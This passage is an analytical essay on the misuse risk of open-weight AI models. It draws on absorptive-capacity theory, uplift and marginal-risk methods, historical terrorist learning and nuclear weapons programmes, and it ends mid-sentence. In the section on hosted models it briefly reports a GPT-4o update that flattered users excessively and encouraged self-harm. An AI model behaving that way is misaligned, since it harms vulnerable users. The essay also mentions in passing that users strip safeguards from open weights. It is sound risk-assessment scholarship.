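# Absorptive capacity and the misuse of open-weight AI models

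## Open weights, uplift and the question of who can use them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine what the model produces from a given input. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text or images through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the finished weights pays only for the computers needed to run them.

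Someone who downloads an open-weight model still has to be able to put it to use. Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and use it. Much of the argument about the malicious use of open-weight models concerns how much of this ability criminals, terrorists and lone individuals have.

People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, so an outsider can run and alter the model but could not rebuild it. Some also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though it may have little effect. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Meta's terms prohibited military use, but users in China allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway.

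### What a download changes

A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's machines, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can record each exchange, screen it for misuse, refuse a request, suspend an account or replace the model overnight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have withdrawn the faulty one.

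*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open weights from closed ones. More people have access; users can customise the model more freely; they can run it on their own hardware; the developer cannot withdraw access; and the developer cannot monitor or moderate what users do. Much of the value of open models comes from these properties. A hospital can use one without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of a language that commercial developers neglect can adapt one to it. Users can also remove safeguards that a developer has trained into the model, because they can change the weights.

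How much monitoring is lost depends on where the model runs. Nobody sees the requests a person makes to a small model on a private laptop. The largest models need data-centre hardware, which many users rent, and a company that specialises in hosting models knows which ones its customers run. Kapoor and colleagues therefore see some room for developers and hosts to moderate use together, although the developer sees none of this use by default.

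Recalling a released model is harder still. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but it doesn't affect the copies people already have. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US Commerce Department report, notes that the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed to evade control by any one party. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as one-directional. A developer can later release a model it wrongly kept closed, but it can't undo a mistaken release.

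### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person or group does at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. If 12 in 100 beginners complete a task with a model's help and 5 in 100 complete it with web search alone (both figures invented), the uplift is 7 percentage points. OpenAI uses this idea in its release rules. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company's study of gpt-oss, says that a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors" that enables them to create known biological threats. A model that can correctly answer a hard question gives counterfactual uplift only if the person asking would have done worse without it.

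Marginal risk, like uplift, is measured against a baseline. It is the risk to society that a release adds to what existing tools, including other models and the internet, already allow. A new open-weight model may give a beginner a great deal of uplift over web search and still add almost no marginal risk, because an equally good model was already available for download.

Kapoor and colleagues turned marginal risk into a procedure with six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

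1. Name the threat, including who the malicious actors are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give the evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the list and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot demonstrate added risk by itself. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) was blunter in its summary of the work. It called an MIT study a cautionary tale because the researchers judged the danger of open models without comparing them with closed models or web search.

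Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, since attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image-editing software had existed for decades but took skill, whereas a non-expert could use an open model that someone else had already customised, and run it on a phone or laptop.

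The judgement on software vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Models have changed a good deal since then. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns. The image case is also instructive because the user needed hardly anything besides the model. The other things a user needs before a model's output is useful, such as skill, materials, equipment, money or organisation, are called complements. Most of the harms that worry governments require many more of them than making the images did.

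In the fourth step, the choice of what to compare the release with can determine the answer. In the invented example, 12 beginners in 100 succeed with the new open-weight model and 5 with web search. Suppose that 11 succeed with the best open-weight model already in circulation, and 6 with a hosted model of the same ability as the new one, because its provider blocks most harmful requests. The release then adds 7 successes in 100 over web search, 6 over the hosted model and 1 over the older open model. If the hosted model's safeguards were easy to get round, the difference between it and the new model would shrink towards zero, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe because it is closed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that open models trail hosted ones by only several months, which is why this comparison comes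 up often.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with closed models and with three open-weight models then available, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The argument for comparing it with open models is sound, since nobody can recall those three and withholding a fourth of equal ability would protect no one. But each release then joins the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this objection, noting that increases that look acceptable one at a time can compound into a substantial one. If ten releases each add 1 success in 100 over their predecessor, the total increase is 10 in 100, but none of the ten assessments would show it. A developer who reports only the comparison with older open models tells readers whether the new release increases the risk, but not how much the risk has grown since people had only web search. That second measurement is probably more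 useful to anybody planning defences.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure has limits. It offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it covers only risks that have already been identified. It also cannot supply missing data. NTIA used the same notion of marginal risk in July 2024 and concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently.

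### Explicit and tacit knowledge

A person can have every relevant document and still fail at a task. The usual explanation is that knowledge can be explicit or tacit. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on, such as a formula, a parts list or a manual. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice or personal contact and find hard or impossible to write down, such as how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell".

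In an old example from steelmaking, Henry Bessemer sold the patent for his process to buyers who sued him when they could not get it to work. They had the explicit knowledge in the patent, but Bessemer could not convey to them how to carry out the process, so he set up his own steel company.

"Hard or impossible" covers two different situations, however. Some know-how stays unwritten because nobody took the trouble to record it, or because experts no longer notice they are using it. Persistent questioning can help experts put part of this into words, and a model trained on many practitioners' notes and conversations may be able to pass some of it on. Other know-how consists of manual and visual skills that people gain only through repetition. How far a model can stand in for an experienced colleague depends on how much of each kind the task requires.

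### Two positions and three claims

On one view, publishing the weights of a capable model spreads expert knowledge to many people who lacked it. Expertise used to take years of study or the help of someone who had studied, and most people with harmful intentions had neither. A capable model answers follow-up questions at any hour, and on a private machine nobody is monitoring its use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* grants that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards; its concern is the highly motivated ones. Tse and colleagues likewise accept that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and adapt that the risk concentrates among well-resourced actors. But they add that once one capable person has altered a model, the altered copy can reach a large number of users. On this view, even if each person has only a small chance of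 success, the overall risk can be serious if many more people try. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), AI developers and the risk-assessment teams at government AI institutes now take seriously the possibility that terrorists will use AI in a major cyber, biological or chemical attack.

The other view is that these people seldom lacked knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues observe that open models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that the internet already offered it. They suggest in a footnote that access to information might not be a major barrier, and that intervening later on the path to an attack might be more effective. Zhang lists six attributes that distinguish one threat actor from another: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial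 capacity and time horizon. A model can plausibly supply some of the knowledge and technical skill, but it is much less obvious how it would supply a trustworthy team, a workshop, money or two years to work undisturbed.

The second view bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them easily passes for evidence for all.

Hardly anyone denies that complements such as practical skill and materials matter, but less follows from this than people tend to assume. Suppose that success requires getting the method right (a chance of 1 in 5), carrying it out competently (1 in 10) and obtaining the materials (1 in 2), and that these chances are independent. The overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 100. A model that raises the chance of getting the method right to 4 in 5 quadruples the overall chance to 4 in 100, even though poor execution and scarce materials keep it low.

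*Complements are the limiting factor.* This much stronger claim means that some complement is so scarce that more of anything else adds little. A better manual, for example, adds little for a group that cannot keep its equipment running. The claim can be true of some actors and not others. A lone beginner may be held back by a lack of practical skill, while a trained team missing one specialism may be held back by a lack of the knowledge a model provides. Anyone making the claim therefore needs to say which actor and task they mean.

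The claim that complements will remain the limiting factor as models improve is a forecast, and it depends on whether models begin to replace them. When a model carries out computer work from start to finish, its user no longer needs to know how. A model that can look at a picture of a failed attempt and suggest what went wrong does part of a teacher's job. Models seem less likely to replace materials, money and trust between conspirators, but that is also a guess, and a finding about the models of 2024 cannot establish it.

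Each kind of evidence on these claims has limits. Theory can explain why complements should matter, but not how much. The history of weapons programmes shows what held back people who had no AI, often with far more money than any terrorist group, but it is little evidence of whether those obstacles will last. Controlled trials measure uplift directly by comparing people who have a model with an Internet-only control, a group that may search the web but not use AI, but their results apply to the volunteers, tasks and models of the day. Tests of a model on its own measure what it can produce, regardless of who is using it. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger as saying that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Recorded misuse involves real offenders, but much use of open-weight models leaves no record, and Özcan and colleagues caution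 against taking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. Expert judgement can address questions that nobody could ethically test, but it depends on the experts' assumptions. Some researchers combine several of these sources. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports. A specialist reviews each scenario, and the result is the baseline for calculating how much risk the models add.

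## The theory of absorptive capacity, from firms to armed groups

From around 1960, many economists assumed that information costs almost nothing to acquire, so once a company's findings leaked, competitors could use them without paying for the research. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, agreed that findings leak but argued that using them isn't free, because a company can learn from competitors and universities only if it has done enough research of its own to follow their work. People debating open weights often make an assumption like the one Cohen and Levinthal rejected, that anyone who can download a model acquires its capabilities.

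A year later, in *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) grounded the idea in psychology and worked out how it applies to organisations.

### Why learning is cumulative

People store new information by linking it to concepts they already hold, so someone with many related concepts takes in more and recalls it more easily. In one experiment that Cohen and Levinthal cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. The Pascal students better understood what the programming concepts meant.

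Learning is therefore cumulative. A person's expertise changes in small steps, and people learn most slowly in fields far from anything they have studied. A quick introduction to the missing background isn't enough, because learning also depends on effort. The psychologist Harry Harlow suggested that if learners stop practising one type of problem before they have mastered it, little carries over to the next.

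A varied background also helps, because when people cannot tell in advance which field a useful idea will come from, someone with broader knowledge is more likely to know something related to it.

### From one person to a group

A group's absorptive capacity depends on its members, but Cohen and Levinthal argue that it is more than the sum of their individual capacities. Someone has to notice useful outside knowledge, and that knowledge then has to reach the person who can act on it. That person may work in another department and think about the problem differently.

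In many organisations a few people, whom researchers call gatekeepers, follow developments outside the group and translate them for their colleagues. The colleagues still need enough background to understand the translation, so even a brilliant gatekeeper does not make a group capable, as Cohen and Levinthal state explicitly.

Groups also face a trade-off between shared and varied knowledge. Members who all have the same training communicate easily but may overlook or reject ideas from elsewhere, while members with nothing in common cannot explain things to each other. Groups do best when their members' knowledge partly overlaps and they have a good sense of who knows what. Three friends plotting together will find this hard to achieve, and a person acting alone has only one background to draw on.

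Cohen and Levinthal think that hiring an expert does less than one might expect to give an organisation the capacity it lacks. Much of what makes an expert useful is knowledge of the organisation's own routines, equipment and needs, which newcomers learn only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite research showing considerable delays before new technical staff become effective.

A company that does no work in a fast-moving field fails to see why new developments matter, so it has no reason to start. If it later sees the opportunity, catching up costs more than keeping up would have. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout. They mention the calculator industry, where the change from electromechanical to electronic devices drove a number of firms out of business. Lockout can result from rational decisions, since at each point the company may be right that starting now isn't worth the cost.

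### The equation

The 1989 paper contains the formal version of the theory. For a single firm, with the research of all its rivals added together, the equation is:

z = M + γ(θR + T)

- z is the technical knowledge the firm gains.
- M is the firm's own research.
- R is the research its rivals do.
- θ (theta) is the share of the rivals' research that leaks out, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The leaked part, θR, is what economists call spillovers.
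- T is useful knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities and government laboratories.
- γ (gamma) is the firm's absorptive capacity, the fraction of all this outside knowledge that it can actually use, again from 0 to 1.

Suppose a firm does 10 units of research and has access to 100 units of outside knowledge (these figures are invented). If its absorptive capacity is 0.5, it gains 10 + 0.5 × 100, or 60 units. If its absorptive capacity is 0.1, it gains only 20 units from the same research and outside knowledge.

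A firm's absorptive capacity, γ, depends on its own research, M, and on how difficult the outside knowledge is to learn, which Cohen and Levinthal call β (beta). More research raises γ, and greater difficulty lowers it. Difficulty also makes the firm's own research more important, because the firm needs more background to understand what it finds. If anybody could use the outside knowledge without special expertise, doing research would have no effect on γ.

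Cohen and Levinthal list several things that make knowledge hard to learn. It may be complex, or nobody may have written it down clearly. The field may build heavily on its own earlier results, or may move so fast that keeping up takes a large staff. The knowledge may also not be "targeted" to the firm's needs. A supplier who explains how to use a particular machine offers highly targeted knowledge, whereas a university physics department mostly doesn't.

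Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory on 1,719 business units belonging to 318 American firms, using research budgets from 1975 to 1977 and a survey of laboratory managers. If less targeted knowledge is harder to learn, firms that depend on it should have to do more research of their own. The data largely fitted this prediction. Research spending rose with the importance of basic science to an industry, but not with the importance of applied science. The exception was computer science, which was classed as applied but looked more like a basic science, possibly because it was changing so quickly. They also ranked four outside sources of knowledge from the least targeted to the most: universities, government laboratories, suppliers of materials and suppliers of equipment. The association with research spending weakened in that order, as the theory predicted. They made no prediction for a fifth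 source, the users of an industry's products, because what users offer varies so much. Its association with research spending was consistently high, which they thought might reflect demand for the products.

This is decent but indirect evidence that companies pay to be able to learn. Cohen and Levinthal measured what firms spent rather than what they learned, and had no direct measure of difficulty.

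Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, found a problem in the equation. Cohen and Levinthal assume that the harder outside knowledge is to learn, the more an extra unit of the firm's own research adds to its absorptive capacity. That is plausible when learning is fairly easy, but if the knowledge is so difficult that the firm can absorb none of it, a little more research will not help. In Leahy and Neary's version, the extra benefit of research rises with difficulty at first and eventually falls. Applied to people, this means that background should matter most for tasks of middling difficulty, because anyone can do the easiest tasks and a little extra training won't make the hardest ones possible.

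### Potential and realised capacity

Shaker Zahra and Gerard George later divided absorptive capacity into four parts. *Absorptive Capacity*, a literature review by van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003), lists them as acquisition, assimilation, transformation and exploitation. A group acquires outside knowledge, comes to understand it, combines it with what it already does, and puts it to use.

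In 2002, Zahra and George called the acquisition and assimilation of knowledge "potential" absorptive capacity, and its transformation and exploitation "realised" absorptive capacity. A company can have plenty of the first and little of the second if its engineers read and understand the research in their field but none of it reaches the factory. Zahra and George proposed the ratio of realised to potential capacity as a measure of how efficiently a company uses what it understands.

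The distinction between potential and realised capacity is useful for judging evidence about AI. A test that asks people questions after they have used a model measures potential capacity at most. Someone who can explain a laboratory procedure correctly has assimilated it, but may still be unable to carry it out. Measuring realised capacity requires observing people doing the task.

Van den Bosch and colleagues also complain that studies of absorptive capacity have multiplied faster than knowledge has accumulated. Researchers have applied the concept to individuals, teams, subsidiaries, companies and entire countries, and have measured it in ways that range from research spending as a share of sales to the number of research communities a firm takes part in. The concept therefore calls for caution, and readers should not expect to find an established figure for the absorptive capacity of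 a criminal gang.

### More knowledge, or easier learning?

Cohen and Levinthal were not writing about AI, so applying their equation to open-weight models is an inference. A model could add to the available outside knowledge, T, as a larger library would. It could also make outside knowledge easier to learn, which lowers β and so raises γ.

The two effects benefit different people. In an example with invented figures, a trained user has an absorptive capacity of 0.8, a beginner has 0.1, and there are initially 100 units of outside knowledge.

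| | Trained user absorbs | Beginner absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 10 |
| Outside knowledge doubles to 200 | 160 | 20 |
| Learning gets easier (capacities rise to 0.9 and 0.5) | 90 | 50 |

Doubling the library gives the trained user 80 more units and the beginner 10. If a model only enlarges the library, it mostly helps people who were already fairly capable. Making learning easier gives the trained user 10 more units and the beginner 40, so it helps unprepared people most, and there are many more of them.

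Economists have found a similar problem in poor countries. A country that is far behind may lack the skilled people it needs to copy what others have developed, even though having more to copy should help it grow quickly. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, conclude that new knowledge benefits countries near the frontier, while countries with little absorptive capacity cannot use it and fall further behind. Better education can change this by raising absorptive capacity.

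There is a good case that a language model makes learning easier. A textbook's author writes for an imagined reader, whereas a model answers a particular user's question in the terms the user requested, and will try again if the first explanation doesn't work. The knowledge it provides is therefore targeted in Cohen and Levinthal's sense. The model also does some of a gatekeeper's work by turning specialist literature into plain language.

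The same theory also provides the objections. Translation by a gatekeeper fails if the listener has too little background. A beginner may not know what to ask or be able to tell a sound answer from a confident mistake, and absorptive capacity by definition includes recognising the value of outside knowledge. Nobody acquires a manual skill by reading about it, however well the text suits the reader. If a model answers every question as it comes up, the user may never put in the effort needed to retain the knowledge, though this matters less for someone who wants to do something only once.

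A model probably both gives people more information to draw on and makes learning easier, in proportions that vary with the task. An experiment could separate these effects by giving the same model to beginners and to trained people and comparing their uplift. Larger gains for trained people would suggest that the model mainly supplies information, while larger gains for beginners would suggest that it makes learning easier, provided the task was hard enough to leave trained people room to improve.

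### Armed groups as learners

Brian Jackson's *Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups* (2001) used research on how firms adopt technology to build a framework for assessing which terrorist groups would seek out a new technology and be able to deploy it. The factors include the technology itself, the group's leadership and structure, its money and people, its surroundings, and its contacts with those who already have the technology.

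Jackson then led a larger RAND study, *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), funded by the US National Institute of Justice. The team examined five cases: the Provisional Irish Republican Army (PIRA), Hizballah, the South-East Asian group Jemaah Islamiyah, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the radical environmentalist movement. They drew on published literature and interviews with intelligence and police officers who had dealt with such groups.

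The study connects eight characteristics with a group's ability to learn: absorptive capacity, command structure, communications, stability of membership, operating environment, links to sources of knowledge, resources devoted to learning, and culture. Several of the others would count as part of absorptive capacity in Cohen and Levinthal's broader usage. RAND uses the term more narrowly, for the fit between new knowledge and what the group's members already know.

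PIRA shows how slow the process can be even for a determined group. When it first obtained rocket-propelled grenades, its members lacked the background to use them, and the early attacks were largely ineffective. It also struggled at first with mortars, which it chose to manufacture itself. Early versions flew off course, failed to explode or killed their operators. PIRA's engineers observed the failures and made changes, and over the years the group became expert. In the equation's terms, this work was M, the group's own research, and each round made the next easier.

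Hizballah's experience with anti-tank missiles is closer to that of someone who downloads a model. In the late 1990s its state sponsors supplied sophisticated missiles and training to go with them. But the training reflected the practice of regular armies, whose large units could defend themselves against a counterattack. Hizballah's small units could not, so the group had to work out its own way of using the missiles. A model that could discuss Hizballah's circumstances might have shortened that process, or it might have repeated the standard doctrine, since that is what most of the written material contains.

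The need for secrecy makes all of this harder for an armed group than for a company. Members pass on tacit knowledge mainly in person, and every meeting risks exposing them to the police. PIRA reorganised into separate cells to limit the damage from informers, but the change remained incomplete, partly because people still had to move between cells to share what they knew. RAND found an apparent dividing line between groups that had a safe place to experiment and those that did not. Because tacit knowledge passes mainly in person, stable membership also matters. PIRA's South Armagh unit kept the same people for many years, made fewer mistakes than other units and often introduced new weapons and tactics.

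Some groups deal with the problem by choosing simpler attacks. The radical environmentalists had no central organisation to train anyone, so they published manuals for acts such as vandalism and arson, which require very little tacit knowledge. RAND also notes that an ambitious project can make a group less dangerous for a time, because it diverts people and money from attacks the group already knows how to carry out. A model could conceivably have this effect by leading an incompetent group into an overambitious plan, but this would be an unreliable safeguard.

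The study's lessons are limited because the team concentrated on successful learners, the groups of greatest concern, and did not try to measure how much each of the eight characteristics contributed. Organisations such as PIRA and Hizballah also had many members and decades in which to learn, so their experience is weak evidence about a lone individual. That such well-supported organisations found new weapons so difficult suggests that isolated people would find them harder still. However, those organisations learned slowly partly because they had no patient expert to consult.

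### Adopting a technology and copying it

A group that can afford and understand a new method may still reject it because adopting it would require too much organisational change. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* examined suicide terrorism across terrorist groups, including those that never adopted it. The tactic is cheap, but it spread unevenly. Horowitz found that which groups adopt an innovation depends strongly on how much organisational change it requires and on the links between groups.

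This is part of what he calls adoption-capacity theory, which he also developed for armies. A military innovation spreads quickly if it is cheap and fits existing organisations, and slowly if it is expensive or requires them to reorganise. An established group with specialists, habits and a successful way of operating may have more to lose from reorganising than a new one has. Long experience also raises absorptive capacity for related methods, so it can help or hinder depending on how different the new method is. By this reasoning, newcomers may be the most ready to build their plans around an AI model, but they also have the least background for using its output.

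Copying an advanced weapon is much harder than adopting a simple tactic. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued against the common belief that a rising power can cheaply imitate the leader's weapons. They compared China's attempts to match American stealth fighters with Germany's naval race against Britain before the First World War. Germany could copy the essentials of a battleship fairly quickly. Stolen plans and reverse engineering are not enough to copy a modern fighter, which is far more complex, because the knowledge of how to make all its parts work together lies in the experience of large teams. In their view, this growth in complexity has made imitation harder overall, even though information now moves more easily.

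Gilli and Gilli were explaining why one of the world's largest economies could not match a frontier weapon, but a terrorist does not need to match one. A crude version of decades-old technology may be enough, and a failure rate that would ruin a manufacturer may be acceptable to someone who needs to succeed only once. Gilli and Gilli's argument is therefore strong evidence that files alone do not transfer a complex capability, but much weaker evidence about how hard it is to do something simple and destructive.

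Islamic State's drone programme shows how much easier it can be to absorb a finished product. The group used small commercial drones to film its operations and observe its enemies, then began attacking with them in 2016. By early 2017 it was regularly using them to drop small munitions on Iraqi forces during the battle for Mosul. In *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018), Don Rassler of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center traced the group's purchases of drones and parts through companies in several countries.

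Much of what made this possible was already built into commercial drones. Flying a small remote-controlled helicopter used to take long practice, but manufacturers had added stabilisation and navigation, which removed most of the learning. Islamic State still had to add a good deal. At that time it held cities, had money and workshops, and could choose from thousands of recruits. Documents recovered in Mosul include standard forms on which drone operators recorded their missions, so the group had a routine for learning from each flight. It had also gained experience by using drones for filming and reconnaissance before it tried anything more difficult.

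An open-weight model is an off-the-shelf product, and running a small one takes little skill. The comparison with drones holds when the output is what the user wants, such as a fake photograph or a convincing letter, or when models carry out tasks themselves. When the output is advice on how to make or do something physical, the user is more like PIRA with its reference books. The drone case also suggests watching for products that people could use alongside a model's advice, since a machine that does the difficult part on its own could make the user's lack of practice irrelevant.

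### What better information does to a chain of stages

These arguments all assume that an attempt has several stages and that a model helps with some more than others. The effect of that help on the whole attempt depends on how the stages combine, as some simple arithmetic shows.

In an invented example, a person attempts a project with four independent stages and has chances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 of passing them. The chance of completing all four is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0012, or about 1 in 800. If a model raises the chance of passing the first stage to 0.8, the chance of completing the project quadruples to 0.0048, or about 1 in 200.

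Now suppose the weakest stage alone decides the outcome, as the slowest machine limits a production line's output. The weakest stage has a value of 0.1 both before and after, so improving the first stage changes nothing. A complement is then the limiting factor, and the person would get exactly as far with a brilliant adviser as with a mediocre one.

Which rule is more accurate depends on the task. Multiplication suits a task with a series of separate steps, each of which a person may or may not complete. The weakest-stage rule suits a task that needs fixed quantities of several things, where a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

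Multiplication also assumes that the stages are independent. Cohen and Levinthal's work gives a reason to doubt this, because knowledge and skill in a field tend to develop together. Suppose that, among 1,000 people, 200 know a method and 100 have the practical skill to apply it. If the two are unrelated, 20 people have both, and a model that raises the number who know the method to 800 brings this to 80. If instead all 100 skilled people already know the method, because they learned both in the same training, then 100 people can carry it out both before and after the model is released. The uplift is zero, although the starting risk is five times higher than in the first case. Real populations presumably lie between these two cases, so simple multiplication probably overstates what better information adds.

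The number of people who try matters as much as each person's chance of success. If 100 people attempt the four-stage project, each with a chance of 0.0012, the expected number of successes is 0.12 and the chance of at least one is 11%. At 0.0048 each, the expected number is 0.48 and the chance of at least one is 38%. A model might also encourage more people to try by making the project look feasible. With 300 people at the higher chance, the expected number is 1.44, twelve times the original figure. The typical user still fails in all three cases, so an assessment based only on that user would not show the increase.

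Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a model of this kind to ask whether the greater danger of a biological attack comes from a few powerful actors or from many weak ones. Each actor has some "power", roughly resources and ability, and has to pass several independent steps. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for an actor with too little power, rises steeply around a threshold and levels off near certainty.

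Their main result is that if an attack did happen, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, in spite of the large numbers of weak ones. With fewer steps, however, the weak can quickly become the likelier source. Invented figures make the reason clear. Suppose that 10,000 weak actors each have a 0.2 chance of passing any step, and 10 strong actors each have a 0.9 chance. These are the expected successes if all of them try:

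| Number of steps | 10,000 weak actors | 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 400 | 8.1 |

Cutting the number of steps from five to four barely changes the strong actors' successes, because they would usually have passed the extra step anyway. But it multiplies the weak actors' successes by five, so that they now succeed more often in total than the strong actors. A technology that removes a step could therefore change who the likely attacker is, even if it makes the remaining steps no easier.

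When the steps differ in difficulty, Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can achieve. This follows from the S-shaped curve. Anyone with a reasonable chance at the hardest step will almost certainly pass the easier ones, so improving those adds very little. If the chances are 0.98, 0.95, 0.02 and 0.97, for example, making the first step certain raises the product by only 2%. The chances still multiply, but the product is close to the chance of passing the hardest step alone. Raising one chance had a large effect in the earlier four-stage example because all the chances there were low.

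Their model places every actor on a single scale of power, so an actor who is better at one step is better at all of them. This simplification matters a good deal for AI, because a downloaded AI model might give a beginner far more knowledge without changing his manual skill, his budget or his contacts.

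## Evidence from nuclear weapons programmes

Several countries already had an account of another country's bomb when they began building nuclear weapons. Each had gained a great deal of explicit knowledge at once, while its workshops, materials and practical skills had not changed. These cases are fairly close to natural experiments on how much a document helps the people who receive it.

In the best-known study of these cases, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If that is right, a drawing or description does not by itself transfer the ability to make a weapon. Their main interest was disarmament. If designers retired without training successors, their know-how would be lost, and a country that later wanted the weapons back would have to repeat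 much of the original invention. The same reasoning applies to a country that obtains the documents but never had the know-how.

The full article, which is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on the wartime history of the Los Alamos laboratory, interviews with weapons designers, and the record of how nuclear weapons spread from country to country.

### Los Alamos and its designers

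The scientists who designed the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico, expected the job to be much smaller than it was. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physicists had understood the principle of the bomb well enough from the start but badly underestimated the engineering.

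This history doesn't prove that the missing knowledge was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the physicists may have lacked explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had. The interviews provide more direct evidence on whether the knowledge was tacit.

MacKenzie and Spinardi spoke to nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories, most of them American. The laboratories had spent decades writing down what they knew, above all in computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines that simulate an explosion. The designers said that these programs still approximated some of the physics and left some of it out. They considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25% of it. Knowing when to trust the programs took judgement, which newcomers acquired by working beside experienced colleagues. One designer had tried to put everything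 into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good ones.

Many interviewees had a motive to stress tacit knowledge, because governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests and designers who opposed it could argue that no computer program would replace testing. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons, in which small errors matter a great deal. Simpler designs tolerate more error. The interviews are therefore better evidence about maintaining a modern arsenal than about making a first, crude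 weapon.

### Countries that started with someone else's design

A country with a detailed description of a nuclear weapon and the necessary materials should have been able to build one quickly if documents were enough. If tacit knowledge matters, the country should have had to redo much of the original work, and its weapon might have differed from the one it meant to copy.

The Soviet Union had documents from the American bomb project, but nobody from that project joined its team. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, handed over a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945, the month before the Americans first tested it. The Soviet team decided that copying the American bomb would be safer than using its own design. Stalin gave the work enormous priority, but it still took four years, slightly longer than the American project. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design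 work, asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. By his account, his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The documents did save effort because, together with the American government's published official history, they made the team confident enough to pursue fewer approaches at once.

Britain had experienced people as well as documents. More than twenty British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos, and after an American law ended the collaboration in 1946 they helped to compile a working manual, largely from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but none of them had seen every part of the laboratory's work, and knowing what the finished product should be like did not tell them how to make it. The first plan for a British atomic research establishment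 provided for fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. Building the bomb took five years, and the team changed the design during that time. Some of the delay came from a shortage of money and from other government bodies' reluctance to release skilled staff, rather than from a lack of knowledge.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for the first five countries to test a weapon allow a rough comparison:

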